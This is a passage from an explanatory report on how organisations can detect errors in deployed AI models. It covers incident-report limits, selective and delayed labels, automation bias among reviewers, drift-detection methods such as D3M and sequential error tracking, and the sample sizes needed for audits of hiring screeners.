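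Those figures may not hold in hospitals. Nabla told the Associated Press that it was working on the problem and had fine-tuned Whisper on medical speech, which may have reduced the errors. The researchers tested Whisper in 2023, and both OpenAI and Nabla may have improved their products since.

An outsider could not easily measure Nabla's error rate, because its product deleted the original audio. The company said it did this for data safety, and there are good reasons not to keep recordings of patients. But the recording is the reference for judging whether a transcript is correct, and without it a doctor has to check the text from memory. A doctor who reads a note soon after the visit will probably notice an invented operation, but could easily miss an invented remark that the patient had been sleeping badly.

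The deletion also prevents later research. If a clinic suspected that the product worked worse for patients with aphasia or strong accents, it could not compare old transcripts with what those patients had said, and would have to collect new recordings with the patients' consent. Thalamus, by contrast, kept every official transcript, so it could find and correct wrong grades later.

### How often such failures occur

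Incident reports can prove that a type of failure is possible, but they can't give its frequency. The number of public reports depends on several things at once:

reports = errors × share that somebody notices × share of those that become public

Two tools can have the same number of public error reports even when one is far safer. If a tool makes 1,000 errors and people notice and publicise 1 per cent of them, there will be 10 reports. If another tool makes 20 errors over the same number of cases and people publicise half of them, there will also be 10.

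The Cortex figures give a rough idea of how many errors can go unreported. If the software had displayed seven grades for each of only 10,000 applicants, about 490 of those 70,000 grades would have been wrong at the accuracy Thalamus claims after its corrections. The company had received 10 reports. Many of the wrong grades may have been on applications that nobody had opened yet, but a count of complaints would still have far understated the errors.

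Public incident databases inherit this problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) covers the ICE case. It lists the developer and technology as unknown and dates the incident to 14 January 2026, when the news coverage began rather than when the tool made its mistakes. It lists two news reports, from NBC and The Independent, but the second relies on the first, so the entry effectively has one source. An automated classifier has filed the incident under a lack of "capability or robustness". Someone who counted the entries in that category to estimate how often models fail under distribution shift would be including a case in which the tool may have been a keyword search.

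These publicly reported incidents are also unusual because in each one somebody could compare the output with something else, such as an official transcript, a recruit's career, a contract's price or a recording. When a screening model wrongly rejects an applicant, there is no such comparison to make, so these errors probably appear in incident reports far less often than they occur. Journalists also have more reason to investigate a government agency or a hospital than a small firm that uses a chatbot to sort invoices, and they have little reason to report that a model worked.

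The reports also do not show whether people would have done better. A clerk who copies grades from thousands of blurred transcripts will get some wrong, and so will a doctor who types notes after a long shift. Choosing between a person and a model requires error rates for both on the same cases.

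## Why mistakes go unnoticed and how monitoring can find them

An organisation can't calculate a model's error rate without knowing the right answers. It usually has them for the cases it used to test the model, but not for new cases. Some of those answers turn up months later and others never do, so the organisation depends on weaker signs of trouble, such as an unusual batch of scores or a reviewer's objection.

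### Right answers that arrive late

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of the delay in learning whether a prediction was right. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and it learns of a loan default months after lending the money. In the paper's main example, a music streaming service predicts, seven days before a subscription expires, whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days of that date. The service waits 37 days to check each prediction.

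Employers wait much longer for evidence that a model is failing. Suppose a firm screens 400 applications a week, takes two months to hire someone and rates new staff after a year. If its model starts to fail today, the first ratings that could reveal the failure will arrive in 14 months, after the model has screened about 24,000 applications.

The firm could use an earlier label, such as a manager's rating after one month. This would shorten the wait, but the firm would then be monitoring how well its model predicts a quick start, and someone who learns slowly may still be among the best performers at the end of the year.

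### Selective labels

Labels are selective when the right answers become known only for accepted cases. An employer sees how its hires perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, a model passes 200 of them, and the employer hires all 200. A year later, 160 are doing well. If 300 of the original applicants could have done the job well, the model wrongly rejected 140 people. If 500 could have, it wrongly rejected 340. The employer's records are the same in both cases and show a success rate of 80 per cent.

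Selective labels can even make a model look best where it is failing. If a screening model rejects almost every nurse who trained abroad, the few it passes are likely to be exceptional. Their excellent reviews would make the model seem especially good at judging foreign-trained applicants. Retraining on the firm's own hires would not correct this, because the new data would include none of the applicants the old model wrongly rejected.

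In the 2026 Greenhouse survey, only 21 per cent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. A quarter had no confidence in their AI systems at all, and 8 per cent said they had no idea what the algorithms prioritised. Yet 70 per cent of hiring managers said AI helped them make faster and better decisions. Because of selective labels, neither group could easily check whether its view was right.

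### Averages that conceal a failing group

Even complete labels can hide a failure if the organisation looks only at the total, as the pooled pymetrics figures did for individual positions. Suppose 3 per cent of applicants send scanned résumés, and a software update raises the error rate on scans from 5 to 30 per cent. If the rate for everyone else stays at 5 per cent, the overall rate becomes

0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 30% = 5.75%

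A manager would probably dismiss such a small rise as chance. Separate figures for scanned résumés would reveal the problem, but only if the firm records which résumés are scans. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the firm would get one on average even if nothing had changed.

### Reviewers who defer to the model

Many organisations ask a person to check a model's output before acting on it, but this helps only if the person disagrees when the model is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use software-checking tools, reviews research on this bias in people. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses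 a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a recruiter makes an error of commission by turning down a good applicant because of a low score, and will make errors of omission if they never open the rejected applications.

Agreement with a wrong output does not prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure. People first judge a case unaided, then see the system's output. The measure counts the cases in which a person switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

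The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The report adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If a tool works well in its first months, reviewers may therefore learn to trust it before a shift makes it less accurate.

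Axios (2026) cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby showing that recruiters process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Checking a model's ranking by reading each application for two minutes would take nearly ten hours, while accepting the ranking takes seconds.

*BiasLab* (2026) summarises an experiment that directly tested deference to AI in hiring. Participants who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Ninety per cent is the maximum, not the average, and people in an experiment have less at stake than recruiters. Still, the result seriously weakens the claim that a human reviewer will remove a model's bias.

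Adding an explanation to each score may not help reviewers catch mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check an extracted grade in seconds if the transcript is on the same screen. To check a rejection, the reviewer has to read the application, and the employer bought the model to avoid that work.

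A more promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's recommendation. The same review reports that this reduces over-reliance. The model would save recruiters no time if they did this for every application, but they could do it for a random sample and compare their decisions with the model's recommendations.

### When the provider changes the model

Customers who use a provider's language model usually can't see when it changes. The provider may install a new version under the same product name or revise the hidden instructions that accompany each request. A vendor may also switch to another company's model. After any of these changes, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use. The effect is similar to that of distribution shift, although the system has changed rather than its inputs.

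An employer would need to retest after any such change, announced or not, because the result can reverse, as the name gaps did between successive OpenAI models.

Customers can look for changes without any new labels. They can keep a fixed set of, say, 200 past applications, run them through the system every week, and count how many decisions differ from those of the first run. Because some systems give different answers to the same input, customers should first run the set several times in one day to see how many decisions normally differ. If 6 decisions normally differ between runs and 30 differ the next month, something in the system has probably changed. At the invented prices used earlier, each run would cost between 40 cents and $4.

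This check shows that the decisions have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. It also can't detect a change in the applicants, because the test applications never change. Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which delays the problem until the provider withdraws that version.

### Comparing new data with old

Most monitoring software watches for changes in the data, since that requires no labels. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. The most successful method overall used the classifier's own outputs:

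1. Run the classifier on a set of old inputs and a batch of new ones, and record its confidence in each of the K possible answers.
2. For each answer, let F(z) be the share of inputs with a confidence of z or less. Find the largest gap between the old and new curves, max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.
3. Calculate how likely a gap at least that large would be if the data had not changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of these K probabilities is below 0.05/K. The division by K limits the false alarms that come from making several comparisons.

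The researchers then altered the set of images, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing most images of one digit. The table shows how often this method detected the change.

| Size of shift | 20 new images | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

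A shift that affects few cases is also hard to detect. When the researchers altered a tenth of the images, the method detected the change 25 per cent of the time with 100 images and 66 per cent with 10,000. A firm may therefore not notice that its model is failing on one small group of applicants.

The method can also flag harmless shifts. It flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. It also flagged photographs of objects taken from a new range of angles, although the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

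Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell which alarms matter. A second classifier learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones and selects the new inputs it most confidently identifies as new. People label those, and the organisation checks the original model's answers against the labels. In the experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs.

An employer can apply a simpler version to a screener's pass rate. In the earlier job-board example, the pass rate fell from 50 to 26 per cent. About 60 applications from before the change and 60 from after would usually be enough to detect a fall that large. The employer could not tell from the pass rate alone which type of shift had occurred. If only the right answers had changed, the pass rate would not move, by the two-worlds argument.

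### Tracking errors as labels arrive

When right answers do arrive, the organisation can monitor the error rate itself. The obvious approach is to test every month whether errors have risen, but repeated testing produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in two years is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that avoids this. It uses the original test set to calculate an upper limit U on the model's old error rate. As each new label arrives, it updates a lower limit L on the new error rate. It raises an alarm when

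L > U + ε

where ε is the increase the organisation is willing to tolerate. The lower limit is wide enough to allow for continual checking. If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the organisation chose in advance, such as 5 per cent, however often it looks.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 per cent on its test set, with an upper confidence limit of 7 per cent, and the employer tolerates a rise of 3 percentage points above that limit. The alarm sounds once the employer can be confident that the new rate is above 10 per cent, so a rise to 9 per cent could continue indefinitely without an alarm. A larger test set would bring the upper limit closer to 5 per cent, which would allow the alarm to detect smaller rises.

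Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and on altered images. In one experiment, they set it to detect a 10-point increase in the error of a small network that read handwritten digits. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed the network. A person would probably have ranked that change as the least serious, below distortions that looked damaging, such as blur or a zigzag drawn over the digit. In another experiment, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm.

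The test makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can detect concept shift. But it needs labels from a representative sample of cases. An employer that uses only its hires' performance records will miss the model's errors on applicants it didn't hire. Late labels delay the alarm, but the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

### Disagreement among models

Models that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on unfamiliar ones, as the 50 image classifiers in the study by D'Amour and colleagues did. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement as a warning sign. Its method, D3M, replaces the last layer of a neural network with one that represents a range of plausible models.

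Before launch, D3M takes a batch of familiar inputs, draws many sets of alternative answers from that range, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. It repeats this for many batches to establish which rates are normal. After launch, it does the same for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest rate is unusually large, e.g. higher than 90 per cent of the rates recorded before launch. It needs neither new labels nor the original training data, which may be too sensitive to keep on a monitoring system.

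The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With 50 new inputs, it raised an alarm in 99 per cent of trials on tissue images from another hospital, 74 per cent on newly collected photographs and 69 per cent on heart patients from other hospitals. The output comparison favoured by Rabanser and colleagues raised an alarm in 87, 12 and 46 per cent of trials. Since the researchers allowed about 10 per cent false alarms, its 12 per cent on the photographs is hardly better than no monitoring.

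D3M's results were less steady, however, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs for the heart patients. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected 82 per cent of the shifts in the heart data and 83 per cent in the photographs, but it needs the training data and further training during use.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied D3M to models that used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

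The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed. If an employer redefines a job, every plausible model could still agree on the old answer, so disagreement would stay low. With very flexible models, disagreement is also weaker evidence that the main model has become worse, because almost any shift can make some of them disagree.

A customer who pays to use a company's language model can't replace its last layer. A simpler substitute is to compare answers from several companies' models, but models trained on much the same web text may make the same mistakes.

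### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

An alarm may come from a change in people's behavior or from a fault in the software that records it. In the streaming example, average listening might fall because customers have lost interest, or because the software failed to match some customers to their listening records and entered zero. The recorded numbers look alike, but only the customers who have lost interest are more likely to cancel.

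Leest and colleagues show why this matters for estimating a model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that customers with zero recorded activity are as likely to cancel as before. Its average error in estimating the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cancellations and false alarms) was 0.01 when customers' behaviour really changed, but 0.16 when the matching failed for half the customers. In the second case, assuming that performance had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

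Their own method recreates both kinds of change on older cases whose right answers are known. An employer could use it like this. Suppose its software has begun to lose the second page of 30 per cent of résumés, and more applicants now come from abroad:

1. Use the software's logs to find out how often the page is missing.
2. Take a set of labelled résumés from before the fault and delete the second page from a random 30 per cent.
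3. Give more weight to the foreign résumés until the mix matches the current applicants.
4. Run the model on these altered résumés and compare its decisions with the known labels.
5. Repeat the test with the second pages restored. The difference estimates how much repairing the software would help.

In experiments on streaming customers with missing data, assuming no change produced accuracy estimates that were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this error to 4.9 points, and the combined method reduced it to 3.0. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

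The method can also identify which faults are worth fixing. In a simulated 12-week run with five faults, the software failed to retrieve many customers' profiles in week 6, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the software recorded payment types would have helped most, although someone using a dashboard that showed only the size of each fault could have concluded otherwise.

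In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. The method can reproduce only changes that someone has identified or that appear in the data used for weighting. If customers similar to earlier ones start behaving differently, the old labels will give misleading results. The faults were simulated, and nobody has yet tested the method in a live system.

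### What is known about language models

None of these four papers tested its method on a language model. The table compares their requirements.

| Method | Needs labels for new cases | Can detect concept shift alone | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison (Rabanser and colleagues) | No | No | Images |
| Error tracking (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Yes, but they can be late | Yes | Simulated data, images |
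| Disagreement (Nguyen and colleagues) | No | No | Images, patient records |
| Reproducing the shift (Leest and colleagues) | No, but needs labelled older cases | No | Tables of data with simulated faults |

Some of these methods should carry over to language models more easily than others. Error tracking treats the model as a black box, so it could monitor a language model's yes-or-no decisions. Output comparison could use a résumé screener's ratings, and a customer could also alter old résumés and run them through the screener again. But Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work, and their detection rates for images may be a poor guide to rates for text. For summaries and other open-ended output, someone would first have to define what counts as an error.

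### How many cases to review

Because every method without labels can miss some failures, organisations need people to check a sample of cases. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's rejections are wrong and a recruiter reviews 59 of them at random. The chance of meeting at least one wrong rejection is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

At five minutes each, the reviews take about five hours. The sample size assumes that the recruiter recognises every wrong rejection. If the recruiter notices only three in five, the rate of visible errors falls to 3 per cent and the sample must grow to 99.

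Finding no errors in a sample of 59 suggests that the error rate is below 5 per cent, but if a firm rejects 18,000 people, a rate of 4 per cent still means 720 wrong rejections. If the recruiter finds one error in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9 per cent.

Measuring a change takes many more cases. To compare an old error rate p₁ with a new one p₂, the number needed in each period is approximately

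n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, n is about 1,060 cases per period, which would take about 88 hours to review. A firm that rejects 300 people a quarter would need almost a year of rejections for each period. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent requires only about 140 cases per period.

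Measuring error rates by group can greatly reduce the number of cases a firm needs to review. In the scanned résumé example, detecting the overall rise in errors from 5 to 5.75 per cent would take about 14,200 cases per period. Detecting the rise from 5 to 30 per cent among the scans alone would take about 33 scans per period, although the formula is rough for samples that small. A firm that suspects a problem in a particular group should therefore review extra cases from it.

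### Trials before and during use

The best time to find a fault is before the model affects anyone. An organisation can run the finished system, with its real prompt and software, on its own past cases. In the Michigan sepsis study, a local test found much lower accuracy than Epic had reported. With 400 labelled cases and an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin of uncertainty is about 2 percentage points either way. If the cases still need labels, adding them at five minutes per case takes about 33 hours.

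An employer can use its past hires to check whether the model would have rejected good employees, but the employer learns little from this about the people recruiters had turned away.

In a silent trial, the model runs on new cases while people make the decisions without seeing its output. This tests the model on current data and avoids automation bias. It also partly solves the problem of selective labels, because recruiters will hire some people the model would have rejected, and the employer can see how they did a year later.

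West Monroe came close to this when it spent six months comparing Gem's sourcing tool with its own manual selection. According to IT Brew, the firm now runs similar tests twice a year, so it may notice later changes in the tool or the candidates. IT Brew doesn't report what the comparison cost or how often the tool and the manual selection disagreed. Much of the cost of a first trial is delayed savings, because recruiters would have selected candidates by hand anyway. Later trials cost more because people have to repeat work that the tool has taken over.

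West Monroe and Gem adjusted the tool to match the reviewers' standards, so if the reviewers had overlooked good candidates of a certain kind, the tool may now overlook them too. An employer could learn more by interviewing a few candidates whom only the tool chose and a few whom only the reviewers chose.

### Reviewing rejections and letting people correct their data

Once the model is making decisions, employers can replace part of the silent trial with a regular review of randomly selected rejections. Patrice Williams-Lindo, who runs a consultancy on workforce and AI governance, told IT Brew that a continuous audit of rejections is essential. This is expert opinion, not a measured result, but the sample sizes above are small enough for most employers to manage a basic check.

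IT Brew lists checking a tool's highest and lowest matches among recruiters' tasks. This may catch absurd results, but it misses applicants just below the cut-off, where wrong rejections are likely to be more common. Reviewers should see rejected and accepted applications mixed together, without the scores, because otherwise they may simply agree with the model. Even then, the review measures disagreement with a recruiter rather than future job performance. Interviewing some of the sampled applicants would provide better evidence but cost more.

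The people affected can find errors that a reviewer would miss. An applicant knows her own grades and employment history, and can check them in a minute if the employer shows her what the software extracted. The wrong grades in Cortex were discovered because the official transcripts were available for comparison, but the applicants could not see what the software displayed. An ICE recruit who had been a compliance officer could likewise have corrected a record that listed him as a police officer.

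The main costs are building the page where people see their data and paying staff to handle corrections. Suppose software misreads the data of 200 out of 20,000 applicants. If 20 of them check their data and report the error, that may be enough to show that most of the errors involve the same document format. The employer can then search for the other 180 affected applicants.

This argument rests on arithmetic, and the share of people who would check is a guess. Applicants also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, so the number of reports would understate the number of errors. Applicants can correct only facts, so if the model misjudges someone whose data are all accurate, a person needs to reread the application without seeing the score.
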